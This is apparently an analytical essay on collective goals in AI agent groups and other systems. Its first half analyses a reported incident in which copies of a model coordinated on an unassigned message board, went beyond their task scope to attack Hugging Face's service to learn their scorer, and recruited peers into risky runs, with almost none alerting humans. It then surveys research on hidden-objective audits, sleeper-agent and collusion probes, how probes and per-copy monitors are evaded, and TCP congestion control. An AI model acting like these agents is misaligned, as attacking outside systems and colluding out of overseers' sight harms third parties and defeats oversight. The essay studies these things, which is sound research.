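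A mean field game mathematically models a large population in which each member responds to what the population as a whole is doing. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* warns that the behaviour of such a population need not resemble anything its members were trained towards. The attack's spread would fit such a model. Participation among agents on the board rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent after one of them reported an early success, and each agent could have joined for its own reasons once the attack looked promising.

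Some agents took risks for the others, which this explanation does not easily account for. A selfish agent should leave the dangerous experiments to its peers and use the results. The investigators noticed no such free-riding, and they found agents running experiments that could help only the others. In some cases, a failed experiment would almost certainly make the agent fail its own task too, and several agents seem to have crashed or ended their own runs. An agent that is about to stop running can't be repaid, so the hope of a returned favour does not explain what it did.

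An agent's offer to end its run for the team is weak evidence of devotion to the group, though, if the agent thinks it has nothing to lose. Recruiters looked for agents that had almost used up their budget of allowed work. They also appealed to agents that thought they had already ruined their chances by seeing the answer in an unapproved way. One agent with a very large budget hesitated, then agreed after reasoning that its own utility was "maybe already near zero" because it too believed it had ruined its chances.

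The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment is a more informative case, because it still expected to pass. When its turn came, it estimated that the experiment might have more than a 20 per cent chance of ruining its run and would add little to what the others knew. It withdrew minutes before handing in its answer.

The simplest explanation of these cases is that each agent wanted to pass and also had a weaker wish to help agents like itself. Each agent would have that wish individually, and they would share it because they were copies of one model. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had included some collaboration with other agents. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), an attempt to reproduce the incident, gives this explanation some support. Agents contacted others much more often when the experimenters added a line telling them they had been trained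 to collaborate. The paper treats this as crude evidence that such training could increase unwanted coordination.

If a group has a goal, its work should also continue when the agent responsible for it disappears. There are a few signs of this. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget, which took over the research. In another case, an agent in charge of a shared piece of work stopped responding. A teammate checked how long others had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown and took over when nobody objected. The missing agent later came back and thanked the teammate. Dozens or hundreds of agents also switched methods when a new one looked more promising.

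The coordination also often broke down. Agents ignored requests to wait and overwrote each other's work. One gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and then went ahead. These failures don't rule out a group goal, since committee members also work against each other, but they make the group look less like a single agent than the best examples suggest.

*The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) draws on research into how people improvise help for one another in a crisis. It argues that the agents formed a social network with its own norms and governance, and that they acted collectively in ways that left individuals worse off. The comparison fits the risky experiments well. But people can follow a social network's norms and help strangers without the network itself having a goal.

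On this evidence, the agents' actions probably had a collective goal in Butterfill and Sinigaglia's looser sense, because the messages coordinated those actions in a way that would normally help to find the method. It is much less certain that the group had a goal in the stricter sense, because a population of similar agents, each wanting to pass and willing to help the others, could have produced nearly everything in the record.

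### How much the coordinators explain

The agent whose name had misled the investigators sent hundreds of assignments, about 10 per cent of all those on the board while it was active. Its share fell from roughly 20 per cent on 9 July to 5 per cent by the day of the main attack. The investigators found that nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received an assignment that came from it, directly or through other agents. With such a small sample, the true share of agents could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 48 per cent.

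That is a lot of influence for one agent among 1,200, but the agents that received an assignment did not necessarily join the attack because of it. Only 25 of the 100 agents in the table mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. This coordinator was not one of the attack's main organisers. It sent some agents to look for something it could use and seemed to give up when they found nothing. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget.

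Other agents did organise the attack, and an AI model picked out eleven as the most important. All eleven had stopped running by early 12 July, and activity then fell sharply. But many ordinary agents stopped at the same moment, probably because some outside process shut them down, so we can't tell whether they would have carried on without their leaders. The drop in activity is therefore much weaker evidence of a leader's goal than a collapse in fish prices after the wholesaler leaves.

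The presence of coordinators and recruiters may explain more about the sacrifices than about the attack. One agent promised to run an experiment that would probably mean losing its task, then tried to delay. Another urged it to keep its promise, arguing that the result would save hundreds of others. The first agent wrote that its gut was against the idea but that fairness required it to go ahead. The investigators could not confirm that it ran the experiment.

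This exchange fits Margaret Gilbert's view, since both agents treated the promise as something owed, whatever they now preferred. But the reluctant agent had also written, "We should obey collective," so some of what looks like concern for the group may have been obedience or a response to pressure.

### The agents that refused

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent joined in. Up to about fifty did not, and the reason is unknown for most of them. The other agents that never took part cannot all be counted as having refused, because many were not using the board at the time.

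The investigators found one agent that judged the attack malicious and decided not to take part. Another took part but avoided steps that might have disrupted Hugging Face's service, because it saw serious ethical risks. Copies of the same model can therefore make different decisions in similar situations, so agents that share a model do not necessarily share a goal.

In a third case, an agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to some data. It first asked the other agents to approve or veto the idea. One vetoed it, saying the email would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get access to something, and the first agent dropped the idea.

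This exchange is the closest the record comes to the decision procedures that French looks for in a company, because an agent submitted its plan to the group and accepted the answer. But the veto was a single reply, apparently from one of the agents that had started the attack, and it ruled out one method without changing the aim.

Refusals like these were rare. Many agents noted that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that thought about alerting a human, but none did.

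### Whether stated reasoning reveals motive

An agent's messages deserve less trust than its private reasoning because it writes them to affect their readers. An agent recruiting a volunteer, for example, has reason to exaggerate how many others the experiment will save. Its chain of thought has no such audience. The investigators searched for agents planning to falsify their reasoning to fool the scorer and found none. The agents seem to have assumed that the scorer would not read their reasoning, although the investigators aren't sure why.

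The agent that withdrew from its own experiment had used the board to promote experiments that would benefit everyone. But its reasoning included a calculation of the risk to itself, which predicted what it did better than its messages had.

People sincerely give mistaken explanations of why they did something, and a model may likewise write a plausible justification for a step it takes mainly out of habit. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, added that its task was impossible and that its peers were taking part, and concluded that it should continue. The agent could have been stating its actual reasons for continuing or making excuses.

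Wijk and colleagues also report that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and acted on a general hope of finding something interesting. "Understanding the scorer" may make those agents' motive sound more definite than it was.

The agents' vocabulary can also mislead. Models learn to write from human texts, so they may readily use words such as "altruistic", "fairness" and "sacrifice" whatever is driving their behaviour. Even plural pronouns are ambiguous. The agent with the very large budget wrote that ending its run would help the "team" but asked whether this "forfeits our chance", and by "our" it meant its own. A researcher who searched the transcripts for plural pronouns might attribute Searle's we-intentions to an agent that was weighing its own interests against the group's.

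What an agent admits can also depend on how someone asks. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, one agent wrote in its report that it had taken the reference answer from Hugging Face, but called this cheating only in reply to a follow-up question. The first statement was accurate about what the agent had done but didn't include its judgment of the act.

It is safer to treat a stated motive as a hypothesis and check what it predicts. An agent that wants only answers should stop when it has them, and these agents did not stop. An agent that wants to understand the scorer should lose interest in Hugging Face if someone tells it how the scorer works. Nobody tried this during the incident. Afterwards, the investigators had no access to the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated, so they could neither try it nor check the stated motives against the model's internal activations.

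### What the agents would have done otherwise

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, which did not include how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The second omission is serious for anyone attributing a goal to the agents, because a system's goal depends partly on what it would do if conditions changed.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) later recreated the start of the incident with control conditions. Half of the agents had tasks they could not finish. These agents asked for help on a message board that nobody had assigned to them, and a single line in their configuration listing the board was enough to start them coordinating. A comparison with one of the controls gave p = 0.0003, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The result suggests that the first step needed no group goal, because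 a stuck agent has its own reason to ask for help.

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that identifying the board does not explain how the agents first converged on it. OpenAI mentions a possible common cause. The research model's training overlapped with a period when agents were already using an improvised board, so its copies may have learned to look for one before the test began.

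None of these experiments shows why the agents joined the attack. To find out, a researcher could rerun the test in a sealed environment with a harmless imitation of Hugging Face and give half the agents an accurate description of the scorer. If the investigators are right about the main motive, far fewer of those agents should attack. The researcher could also guarantee some agents a pass and see whether they still helped the others, which would distinguish wanting to pass from wanting to help. To test the coordinators' role, the researcher could shut them down and leave the other agents running.

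## Interpretability of single agents and how far it carries over to groups

Even if OpenAI had not deactivated the main model, the investigators of the Hugging Face attack would have needed a way to find a goal in an enormous set of numbers. Researchers have made some progress on this problem for single networks, but it is harder for groups, partly because a group's goal may not be inside any of its members.

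A network's weights are numbers set during training, and they normally stay fixed while the network works. Its activations are the intermediate results it calculates for a particular input, so they change from moment to moment. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to infer some property from the activations.

### Finding a plan in a puzzle-playing network

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a character pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. A careless push can make a level impossible to solve, so thinking ahead helps. The network had learned by trial and error, without being given a model of the game, yet it solved more levels if it had to wait a few steps before moving. It might have used the time to plan, or it might only have learned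 rules of thumb that work better with more computation.

Bush and colleagues count a system as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They guessed that the network would keep two predictions for each square of the board: the direction from which the character will next step onto it, and the direction in which the character will next push a box off it. Each prediction can be up, down, left, right or never. An observer can learn the true values only by watching the rest of the game, so a probe that predicts them correctly beforehand is detecting what the network is about to do.

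Each of the network's three layers holds 32 activations for each square. For each of the five values, the probe multiplies these by 32 learned weights and adds up the results, then picks the value with the highest total. With only 160 weights, it can't do much computation of its own. Bush and colleagues also trained similar probes on the board instead of the activations, and these did far worse, so the network had apparently already computed the predictions.

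The predictions form routes when drawn as arrows on the board. Several routes grow at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In one level, the network began with an obvious route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one because the obvious route would not have worked. When the network had to wait five steps before its first move, the routes came to match its later behaviour more closely.

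The routes could still be a by-product of decisions made elsewhere in the network. To rule this out, Bush and colleagues changed the routes. They designed levels with a short and a long route to the same result, and added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations of squares on the short route. They also added the weights for an arrow leading into the long route. The table shows how often the network then took the long route to solve the level, which it would normally avoid.

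| Layer changed | Character's route: probe's weights | Character's route: random numbers | Box's route: probe's weights | Box's route: random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The comparison with random numbers of similar size matters because some of them also sent the character the long way, and the results varied greatly between random sets. A change in behaviour after someone alters a network is therefore weak evidence unless they predicted it and other alterations of the same size rarely produce it.

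Such a route is more like an intention than a goal, because it is a course of action that guides what the network does next. The network still got the boxes onto the targets after its route changed, which suggests that its goal stayed the same while its means changed. But Bush and colleagues already knew the goal, because training had rewarded it, and they did not look for a representation of it in the network. They also found signs of planning in another type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but left open whether networks in general learn to plan.

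### Models trained to hide a goal

An auditor may not know what to look for. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) deliberately created this situation in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They taught a language model about supposed errors in reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited others it had never been rewarded for exploiting, so it seemed to have learned a general aim of pleasing the reward model, not just separate habits.

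Four teams who knew neither the aim nor the training then investigated the model, and three of them discovered the aim. Their methods included splitting the model's activations into simpler features, prompting it to reveal the aim and searching its training data. The fourth team had access to neither the weights nor the training data, and failed. The result shows that an audit can succeed, but not how much examining the model's internals contributed, because the successful teams could combine methods.

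Probes have had some success with hidden goals too. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) cites earlier work in which probes detected "sleeper agents", models trained to turn harmful when they see a trigger, and two 2026 studies, by Cooney and colleagues and by Hollinsworth and colleagues, in which probes detected models denying hidden goals they had been trained to have. A third 2026 study, by Haralambiev, found that a model trained to believe in its harmful goal can evade such probes. This is presumably because the probes respond to something like a conflict between what a model says and what it holds to be true or right, and a model that sincerely believes in its goal has no such conflict.

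A probe can also respond to the subject of a text. Mohsin and Rahman note that probes for lying catch lies with few false alarms but also react to honest text about deception. An auditor checking whether a model has a goal has to make sure the probe is not just detecting discussion of that goal.

### Can one find a goal by looking inside?

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this approach can work in general. One of their arguments is that systems can pursue the same goal through completely different internal processes. For example, one mouse might find cheese by following its smell and another by remembering the maze. A probe trained on the first mouse could fail on the second. A single system may also have several ways of pursuing one goal.

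They also argue that a goal depends partly on the agent's surroundings. They imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. Similarly, an astronaut may be travelling to Venus while thinking of it only as the Evening Star. Someone who could read the mouse's activations perfectly would find "yellow" but might not learn that the mouse is searching for cheese.

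The second argument shows that activations alone are not enough, but an investigator can usually test behavior too. Once a probe has found "yellow", the investigator can put a yellow sponge in one corner and white cheese in another. If the mouse runs to the sponge, we have learned that it was tracking yellow, and we can still say that tracking yellow normally leads it to cheese.

A more troubling possibility is that a system doesn't represent the outcome at all. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a study of mice by El-Gaby and colleagues, which found brain activity that tracked how far a mouse had got through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to mean that a mouse can reach a goal by tracking its progress, without representing the goal explicitly. If so, a probe for the goal would find nothing, even though a probe for progress might work well.

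To support their case, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved separating two clusters of points. They then tested whether linear and nonlinear classifiers could identify which task a network had learned from its raw weights. Neither type did better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, but concede that the classifiers may be at fault.

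I think the experiment shows less than this. Suppose a network multiplies its input first by one weight and then by another. Weights of 2 and 3 multiply the input by 6, as do weights of 1 and 6 or of −2 and −3. A classifier that sees only the separate weights has to learn that their product matters. In a network with many weights per layer, this is much harder to learn from a thousand examples. The weights still determine everything the network does, so they contained the information the classifier needed. Anyone who had run the networks on a few points could probably have told the tasks apart at once.

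Probes of activations avoid much of this problem. They read what a network calculates for particular inputs, and researchers usually train and use them on the same network, or on copies that started from the same weights. The 32 activations in the Sokoban network meant the same thing from one level to the next. The failure on raw weights is therefore weak evidence about how well such probes work, but it is a reason not to expect a probe trained on one model to work on an unrelated one.

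Rajcic and Søgaard aim their criticism partly at Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, who did use activations. Xu and Rivera call behaviour goal-directed if it looks more like the work of something maximising a reward than like behaviour picked at random. They train a classifier to give the probability, p, that it came from the reward-maximiser, and define:

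goal-directedness = p ÷ (1 − p)

If the classifier is 80 per cent sure, for instance, the score is 4. In a stricter version, both kinds of behaviour maximise some reward, but one kind is rewarded in only a few situations. Earning a rare reward requires looking further ahead, so Xu and Rivera count such behaviour as more goal-directed.

To apply this to a language model, they further trained copies of LLaMA-2-7B on school mathematics problems. Some copies received feedback on every word or word fragment of a text, and others on only one, chosen at random. A classifier learned to distinguish the two kinds by their activations. It then correctly ranked copies trained on a different set of mathematics problems, scoring those with feedback on one fragment highest, those with feedback on ten next, and those with feedback on everything lowest.

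So a classifier can detect something in activations that carries over to new material. But all these copies were learning to solve mathematics problems and differed only in how much feedback they got, so the classifier may have been detecting how much the training had changed each copy. Xu and Rivera call their evidence preliminary and acknowledge that it is hard to establish the true answer to check a score against. Neither their result nor the experiment on raw weights is evidence about whether one can read a particular goal from activations.

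### Scoring several agents at once

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) applied probes to groups. In the main experiment, four agents discuss a case and vote between two options. In half of the runs, two agents have instructions to push the worse option without being noticed, and a private channel for planning this. Rose and colleagues trained a probe to tell colluding agents from honest ones and used it to give each agent a suspicion score.

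They then had to turn four scores into a verdict on the group. One rule takes the highest score, while another takes the average of the top two minus the average of the bottom two. If the agents score 2, 2, 0 and 0, both rules give 2. If they score 2, 0, 0 and 0, the first rule still gives 2 but the second gives only 1, because it tests for a pair of high scores. A third method ignores the scores and measures how similar the agents' activations are, averaged over all pairs. No method was best in all the tests, and Rose and colleagues explain that the best choice depends on how many agents collude and how strongly the collusion shows.

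They report results as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen colluding run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. All four models reached 1.00 on committee cases from subject areas the probes were not trained on.

Rose and colleagues next tried the same probes on a card game in which one agent counts the cards and uses a prearranged code to hide the count in its table talk, and its partner bets accordingly. The best method for each model scored between 0.99 and 1.00. Claude models that only read the conversation could not tell colluding runs from the others without examples of such codes. When given examples of the committee discussions that the probes had learned from, Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of the 20 colluding runs.

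The probes did less well on six other kinds of task, such as sabotaging a code review or talking up a share price. On Llama-3.1-70B, the best method caught 38 per cent of colluding runs with false alarms limited to 1 per cent. That figure is rough because there were only 36 honest runs, so a single false alarm would exceed the limit.

In all these tests, someone had told the agents to collude. Rose and colleagues tested whether the probes also work without such instructions, using a setting devised by Shi and colleagues in which two agents have to approve or reject each other's work. A software fault prevented the agents from sending enough of their work to be checked properly, but they approved it anyway in 229 of 480 rounds. Three of the five methods performed at chance on these rounds, and the other two reached 0.64 and 0.73.

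It is unclear what a correct answer would have been here, since Rose and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the agents deliberately colluded or just judged badly. Their working definition of collusion also leaves out intentions and requires only that agents communicate and then take an action the operator counts as harmful. A stricter version would require that the agents would not have acted this way without the messages, but checking this means rerunning the episode with the messages removed. Even a perfect detector of collusion under the working definition would not show whether a group had a goal.

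### Instructions and decisions

A probe that separates colluders from honest agents may be detecting any difference between them. In the experiments with instructed agents, every colluder had received a secret instruction and no honest agent had. Mohsin and Rahman tested whether the probes were detecting only the instruction. They ran 2,500 committee discussions, mostly modelled on those of Rose and colleagues, and added agents that received the same instruction plus a sentence saying they had decided not to go along, and that then refused.

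The published method did not distinguish the colluders from the refusers (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt another published detector, which is meant to flag agents whose activations differ from normal. It flagged 88 per cent of colluders and 85 per cent of refusers.

They also found a problem in how researchers score such tests. If a detector runs after the vote, the record already contains the result. A rule that used no probe and flagged any group in which someone voted for the colluders' option reached 0.990. Before the vote, the rule had no votes to check. They therefore scored every attempt at collusion before the vote, whether or not it later succeeded.

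Next, they trained a better probe by including refusers and honest agents with private channels among the examples of innocent behaviour. It separated colluders from refusers perfectly. But when they deleted the instruction and the private messages from the text and ran the same public statements through the model again, the score fell to 0.61. It fell less, to between 0.75 and 0.80, with two other models and with a code-review task. Deleting text also gives the probe inputs unlike its training data, which may explain part of the fall.

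Mohsin and Rahman also trained a probe that could not rely on the instruction. They gave a new set of agents the same instruction, told them they could decide for themselves whether to go along, and trained the probe to separate those that joined from those that refused. The table compares the two probes by AUROC.

| What the probe has to separate | Probe trained on instructed colluders | Probe trained on free choices |
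|---|---|---|
| Colluders from refusers | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same, with the instruction and private messages deleted | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Agents that freely joined from agents that freely refused | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Agents with the goal trained into their weights from agents with honest training | 0.995 | 0.928 |

The probe trained on free choices comes closest to detecting an intention, because the agents had the same instruction but made different decisions. Still, it caught only 45 per cent of attempts at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, and more training examples did not help. Its worst false alarms were honest agents coordinating in private, so it seems to detect agreement with a partner more than a secret aim.

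The last row of the table is the best evidence here that one can read a goal itself. Mohsin and Rahman further trained some copies of the model on colluders' replies, with the instructions removed. These copies voted for the colluders' option 96 per cent of the time, although no prompt mentioned collusion, while copies trained on honest replies never did. Both probes identified the colluding copies, even from messages written before any of them had argued for the option in public.

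Rajcic and Søgaard's argument gives reason to expect a worse result, since a goal from training and a goal from a prompt could easily look different inside the model. But all the copies came from one model, the test covered only ten scenarios, and Mohsin and Rahman point out that the probes may have picked up some other trace of the colluders' replies. At the alarm level used in the earlier tests, the first probe flagged every group with the trained-in goal, but also 21 per cent of the groups with honest training and 28 per cent of those with no extra training.

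As in the Sokoban study, Mohsin and Rahman then altered the activations that the probe was reading. When they erased the probe's direction from the colluders' activations, the share of attempts that succeeded fell from 41 to 26 per cent. Erasing a random direction made no such difference. Adding the probe's direction to refusers' activations did not make them collude, even when the addition was strong enough to garble their text. The model thus appears to use this information when it colludes, but the information does not control its choice the way the arrows controlled the Sokoban network's route. Mohsin and Rahman suggest that the information represents having a live goal that one has not refused, but they say they have not tested this directly.

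They also tried their probe on collusion that arose without instructions, using episodes that Shi and colleagues had released. The probe performed at chance (0.50), while a simple count of the words in the conversation reached 0.89 because the agents colluded openly. Rose and colleagues had found that the agents put their collusion into words in only two of 229 cases. The difference may be because the two studies used different episodes, and because Rose and colleagues looked at the agents' justifications and reflections while Mohsin and Rahman describe the shared channel. Neither study has shown that its probes reliably detect collusion that arises without instructions.

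### Goals that no member has

These methods look for members that have the goal. This is clear from the way Mohsin and Rahman pick out suspects when the number of colluders is unknown. For every possible set of suspects, they calculate:

suspicion = (suspects' average score − others' average score) ÷ √(1/number of suspects + 1/number of others)

If four agents score 2, 2, 0 and 0, the two high scorers together get (2 − 0) ÷ √(1/2 + 1/2) = 2. Either of them alone gets about 1.15, as does the pair plus a third agent, so the rule selects the pair. The rule identified the right agents before the vote almost every time, but mostly because the probe could detect which agents had received the instruction.

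This calculation doesn't require the agents to be working together. In an early version of the experiment, the probe flagged a lone "colluder" every time. It could presumably also flag two agents that had the same secret aim but didn't know of each other, like the two hunters who shot the same bear.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Mohsin and Rahman cite a 2026 study in which Makins and colleagues split an attack among several copies of a model. Monitors that checked one copy at a time missed the attack, unless the defender knew which copies belonged together. If each part also looks harmless to the copy carrying it out, there may be nothing suspicious in any copy's activations. In this case, whoever split up the attack had the goal, but a group could in principle divide the work this way without anyone planning it.

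Comparing the agents' activations, as Rose and colleagues did in one of their methods, might pick up a pattern that no agent shows alone. However, the colluders in their main tests had instructions to collude. The method scored 0.64 on the approvals that nobody had asked for, but it is unclear whether those agents had any joint aim. We therefore do not know whether the method would find a goal that no member has.

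A group can also store a goal in places that a single model doesn't have, such as a shared task list. If AI agents work from such a list, an investigator can read it without a probe and change an entry to see whether the agents' work changes. This is the same kind of experiment as adding an arrow to the Sokoban network's plan, but far easier to carry out and interpret.

| | A single model | A group |
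|---|---|---|
| Where a goal might be | In the weights, the activations or the prompt | In any of these for each member, in messages, shared files and decision rules, or only in how the members' actions combine |
| What investigators can read | Every activation, if they have the weights | Members' activations if all the models are open, and any records the group keeps, but not the inner states of human members or channels nobody has found |
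| What they can change | Directions in the activations, the weights and the prompt | The same in each member, as well as messages, files, rules and the membership itself |
| How they can check a finding | Train a model with a known goal, and compare with random changes | Give some members a known goal, and compare with members that refuse it |
| What they may miss | Goals stored in an unfamiliar form, or partly defined by the surroundings | Also goals that no member has, and members outside the chosen boundary |

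The row on checking shows the largest gap. Researchers can train a goal into a single model and then see whether an auditor finds it. To do the same for a group, they would need a group known to have a goal that its members lack. The actor-critic system is a simple candidate, because the pair maximises reward although neither part does, and researchers can inspect both parts. A method for finding group goals should at least be able to find that one.

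### The same test at two scales

Jørgensen and colleagues use causal abstraction to say when a group acts as one agent. Researchers also use it to show what a single network is computing. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) propose it as a foundation for this research on single networks.

Suppose a network has learned to add three numbers, and a researcher suspects that it adds the first two and then adds the third. Given 1, 2 and 3, it answers 6. The researcher gives it 4, 5 and 6, and records the activations that she thinks hold the sum of the first two numbers, which is 9. She copies these activations into the first run. If she is right, the network should answer 9 + 3 = 12. If its answers match the procedure's for every pair of inputs, the procedure is a valid abstraction of the network for those inputs. The test is less convincing if she searched through many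 sets of activations until one worked.

Jørgensen and colleagues base their notation partly on Geiger and colleagues'. They say earlier work on causal abstraction dealt with models without agents, so they had to add decisions and utilities. In their simulation of countries voting on pollution, the citizens correspond to the activations and the country's choice corresponds to the simple procedure.

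The two kinds of test support different conclusions. The researcher studying the adding network learns where it stores an intermediate result, but adding numbers is not a goal. Jørgensen and colleagues can show that a group acts as though it had a goal, but they judge this from its behaviour and do not require anything in the group to represent the goal.

Two of their voting systems show how much this can matter. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, somebody must add up the citizens' reported preferences, so an investigator could find the country's utility function in the working papers. Under median voting, nobody calculates such a function, yet treating the country as a single agent predicted its behaviour almost as well. If a real goal requires an inner state that represents the outcome, as Okasha is inclined to think, only the first country has a plausible candidate for that state.

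## Does the Internet have goals?

Internet engineers have studied a case like median voting since the 1990s. Millions of computers follow simple rules for sharing network links, and under certain conditions they jointly maximise a quantity that none of them calculates. But "the Internet" also includes the companies that carry one another's traffic and the people and programs that post things online. Whether the Internet has goals may depend on which of these layers we mean.

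### What the designers wanted

David Clark, one of the Internet's chief architects, set out its aims in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* (1988). The main aim was to make effective shared use of networks that already existed. Below it he listed seven others in order of importance:

1. Communication should continue when networks or gateways fail.
2. The Internet should support several types of communication service.
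3. It should work over many kinds of network.
4. Different organisations should be able to manage their own parts.
5. It should be cost-effective.
6. Connecting a new computer should take little effort.
7. It should be possible to account for the resources that people use.

Clark attributed the order to the project's military origins. An army expects to lose equipment and cares less about billing, whereas the designers of a commercial network would put accounting much nearer the top.

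The ranking mattered when two aims conflicted. The designers kept the information about each conversation in the computers at its two ends, so that the conversation would survive the loss of a gateway between them. This made it harder to charge for conversations, because the gateways kept no record of them.

All this is good evidence of a designed purpose, but the list omits the behaviour that looks most like a goal today, which is dividing a crowded link among its users. In October 1986, the data rate between two sites in Berkeley, a few hundred metres apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40 because computers kept resending data into queues that were already full. Van Jacobson and others then added rules that made each sender slow down when the network was congested.

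### How local rules can maximise a total

These rules, called congestion control, are part of TCP, the protocol most computers use to deliver data reliably. In the classic version, a sender raises its rate in small steps while its data gets through. When a packet goes missing, which usually means a queue has overflowed, the sender halves its rate.

Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, analysed a general family of such rules by treating congestion as a price, though no money is involved. The price of a link might be the share of packets it loses or the time they spend in its queue. It rises when the link is overloaded and falls when the link has spare capacity. Each sender responds to the total price along its path.

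A simple example has two links in a row, each with a capacity of 1. One long flow of data crosses both links, and each link also carries a short flow of its own. Each sender sets its rate to 1 divided by the total price it faces.

If both links start with a price of 1, the long flow's total price is 2, so it sends at 1/2, while each short flow sends at 1. Each link then receives 1.5, more than it can carry, so the prices rise. At a price of 2, the long flow sends at 1/4 and the short flows at 1/2, which leaves a quarter of each link idle, so the prices fall. They settle at 1.5, where the long flow sends at 1/3, the short flows send at 2/3, and both links are full.

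This division of the two links gives the highest possible sum of the logarithms of the three rates. The logarithm of a rate increases by 1/rate for each small unit added, which is 3 for the long flow and 1.5 for a short one. Moving a little capacity to the long flow takes the same amount from each short flow, so the gain of 3 cancels the two losses of 1.5. The senders reach this maximum even though each has information only about its own rate and the congestion on its own path.

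Kelly and colleagues call such a division proportionally fair, meaning that the percentage gains and losses from switching to any other division would not add up to more than zero. Equal shares of 1/2 are not proportionally fair, because switching to 1/3 for the long flow and 2/3 for each short flow reduces the long flow's share by 33 per cent but increases each short flow's share by 33 per cent.

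They also proved that the rates return to the optimum after a disturbance. The proof uses what Kelly and colleagues call "the network's implicit objective function", whose value keeps improving until the rates settle. ICIR's *Global Optimization with End-to-End Congestion*, an annotated reading list, describes the rules in the proof as similar to those in TCP, so the theory did not yet exactly match the software people were running.

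Low (2003), in *A duality model of TCP and queue management algorithms*, started from the algorithms that senders and queues run. He treated them as two halves of one calculation, in which senders adjust rates and queues adjust prices. He derived the utility function that each algorithm implicitly maximises from the algorithm's own rule, whereas inverse reinforcement learning infers a utility function from behaviour. He and a co-author had already checked the model in simulations, though these leave out much of what happens on a real network.

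A textbook approximation for Reno, the classic version of TCP, gives a sender's rate as a constant divided by the product of its round-trip time (how long data takes to arrive and be acknowledged) and the square root of the loss rate. The loss rate is therefore proportional to 1 ÷ (rate² × round-trip time²). If the loss rate is treated as a price, the matching utility is proportional to −1 ÷ (rate × round-trip time²). Reno senders therefore act together as though they were minimising the sum of their inverse rates, with less weight given to connections with longer round-trip times.

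### Telling four goals apart on two links

Networks could divide capacity in other ways. Virtamo's lecture notes, *Fairness*, give the general form, which is to choose a utility function and find the rates that maximise total utility without exceeding any link's capacity. The choice of function greatly affects the long flow. If the long flow's rate is x, each short flow gets 1 − x, and the total throughput is x + 2(1 − x) = 2 − x. A network that maximised throughput would give the long flow no capacity, because it uses capacity on two links to deliver one stream of data.

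The sum of inverse rates, 1/x + 2/(1 − x), is smallest when (1 − x)/x = √2, so x is about 0.41. Giving all three flows a rate of 1/2 makes the smallest rate as large as possible.

A measurement of 0.41 is not enough to identify the network's goal, because a network that maximised the sum of logarithms and gave the long flow a weight of 1.41 would produce the same figure. The investigator should therefore change the network, for instance by doubling the capacity of the second link, and measure again.

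| Candidate goal or rule | Long flow's rate, both links of capacity 1 | Long flow's rate, second link doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise throughput | 0 | 0 |
| Maximise the sum of log rates | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| The same, counting the long flow 1.41 times | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Minimise the sum of inverse rates | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Maximise the smallest rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| No goal: always give the long flow a third of the first link | 0.33 | 0.33 |

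The second measurement separates both the pair at 0.41 and the pair at 0.33, which includes a fixed rule with no goal. Real rates fluctuate, so 0.49 and 0.52 might be hard to distinguish. Raising the second link's capacity to 10 would widen the gap, changing the values to 0.50 and 0.58.

Differences in round-trip times can make the comparison misleading. If the long flow's round trip takes twice as long as the others', Reno gives it only 0.26 when both links have capacity 1. This result favours local traffic, but as a by-product of the rule, because distant senders detect congestion later and speed up more slowly. Someone who ignored the delay would find no match in the table and might conclude that favouring local traffic was the network's goal.

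### An optimum without a goal

The senders meet Nagel's criteria of plasticity and persistence, but so does the marble in the bowl. The marble's energy falls until it comes to rest, much as the network's objective function improves until the rates settle. The fact that a system optimises some quantity is therefore weak evidence that it has a goal.

The network adapts better than the marble when link capacities change, because it reaches a new division of capacity among the senders each time. But each sender follows the same rule throughout. So, as with the ants carrying their load, the new division looks like a fresh choice only if the description leaves out the congestion signals.

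A more demanding test is to break the connection between the signal, packet loss, and the outcome. On a radio link, interference sometimes causes packet loss. Reno senders slow down anyway, even if the link is half empty, and they will keep doing so for years. If they had high total utility as a goal in the strict sense, we would expect them to stop responding to a signal that had become misleading.

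In 2016 engineers at Google responded by introducing BBR, an algorithm that estimates how much data the network path can carry instead of waiting for packets to be lost. As with the thermostat, the Internet adapted only if we count its designers as part of it.

### When senders follow different rules

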